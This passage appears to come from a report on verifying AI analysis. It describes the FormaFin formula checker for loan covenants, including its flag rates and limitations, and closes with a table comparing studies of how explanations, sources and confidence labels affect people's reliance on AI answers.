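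FormaFin uses a small language model to translate each covenant into a formula once. A solver, a program that works out exactly when a formula is true, then applies the formula to each quarter's figures. During training, Hall and Eiers rewarded the model for formulas that gave the right result just below, at and just above each limit. For a limit of 3.0, for example, the formula should accept ratios of 2.94 and 3.0 and reject 3.06. The same kind of test also catches a discount function that fails for an order of exactly $100.

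FormaFin checks another model's analysis by comparing the answers with its own and flagging any that differ. Hall and Eiers tested this on seven models' answers to 2,527 questions about 143 covenants. FormaFin flagged 95.6% to 99.7% of the wrong answers and about 4% to 6% of the right ones.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most accurate of the seven models, got 97.0% of the questions right and about 76 wrong. FormaFin flagged all but about three of those errors, along with about 140 right answers. A reviewer would therefore have about 212 answers to examine instead of 2,527, and about one in three would be wrong.

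FormaFin is less accurate than Claude Sonnet 5.5, scoring 94.8% on a slightly different measure. It still works as a check because the two methods rarely produce the same wrong answer. A reviewer who asks a model to confirm its own work loses this advantage.

Most false flags come from covenants that FormaFin has mistranslated. Hall and Eiers therefore trained a second version and used the solver to test whether the two versions' formulas always gave the same result. The results always matched for 132 of the 143 covenants. On those, FormaFin flagged at most 0.8% of correct answers and caught at least 94.4% of errors. An analyst would have to read the other 11 covenants, with an example from the solver showing where the formulas differ. Once the analyst has settled on a formula, the software can reuse it every quarter.

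For 19 of the 132 covenants, the two formulas matched each other but differed from the answer key in some circumstances, usually because they applied a limit at the wrong time around its starting date. An analyst could look for these timing errors by comparing each start date in the formula with the agreement.

Someone also has to check the figures entered into the formula. The test supplied EBITDA as a single number, but a real agreement may define which costs a borrower can exclude from it. If the borrower excluded a cost that the agreement doesn't let it exclude, the formula would give an exact answer based on the wrong earnings.

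The results would probably be worse at a bank. Hall and Eiers used invented financial figures and had two language models, not lawyers, produce the answer key. They kept only covenants on which the two models agreed, which favours simple ones. FormaFin was also less accurate on covenants with date schedules or special conditions (89%) than on the rest (96%).

Even so, the checker is good at catching rule errors, which people often miss. The method needs a rule with numerical limits, so it could extend to investment limits or bank capital ratios. It can't check whether a company acted reasonably or whether a court case supports an argument.

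### The designs side by side

The table gives changes in people's accuracy in percentage points, except in the last four rows. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance. The studies used different tasks and comparisons, so effect sizes can't be compared directly across rows.

| Design | Effect when the tool is right | Effect when the tool is wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
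| Explanation added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | +11 | −5* | 6 seconds more |
| Sources added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | +6* | +10 | 21 seconds more |
| Explanation and sources added (Kim and colleagues) | +13 | +1* | 24 seconds more |
| Quotations instead of no help (Jain and colleagues) | +8 | +3* | Not compared |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict instead of no help (Jain and colleagues) | +15 | Clearly worse | Not compared |
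| Three paragraphs instead of the whole article (Irons and colleagues) | −7 | +7* | 13 seconds less |
| Explanation instead of the whole article (Irons and colleagues) | +7 | −33 | 20 seconds less |
| Written reasoning added to a verdict (Chen and colleagues) | +3 | −7 | 5 seconds more |
| Highlighted words added to a verdict (Chen and colleagues) | +2* | −2* | 5 seconds more |
| Two candidate answers instead of no help (Xu and colleagues) | +17 | +5* | Not compared |
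| Low-confidence label instead of high (Warren and colleagues) | Slightly less belief in the answer | Slightly less belief in the answer | Not compared |
| Marks on possible errors and omissions (Accenture and MIT) | Not measured | 54% of omissions detected, up from 17% | No clear change |
| Question about a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Little evidence | Less overreliance | No extra mental effort |
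| Formula check on loan covenants (Hall and Eiers) | Flags about 4% to 6% of right answers | Flags about 96% to nearly 100% of wrong answers | People examine only flagged answers |
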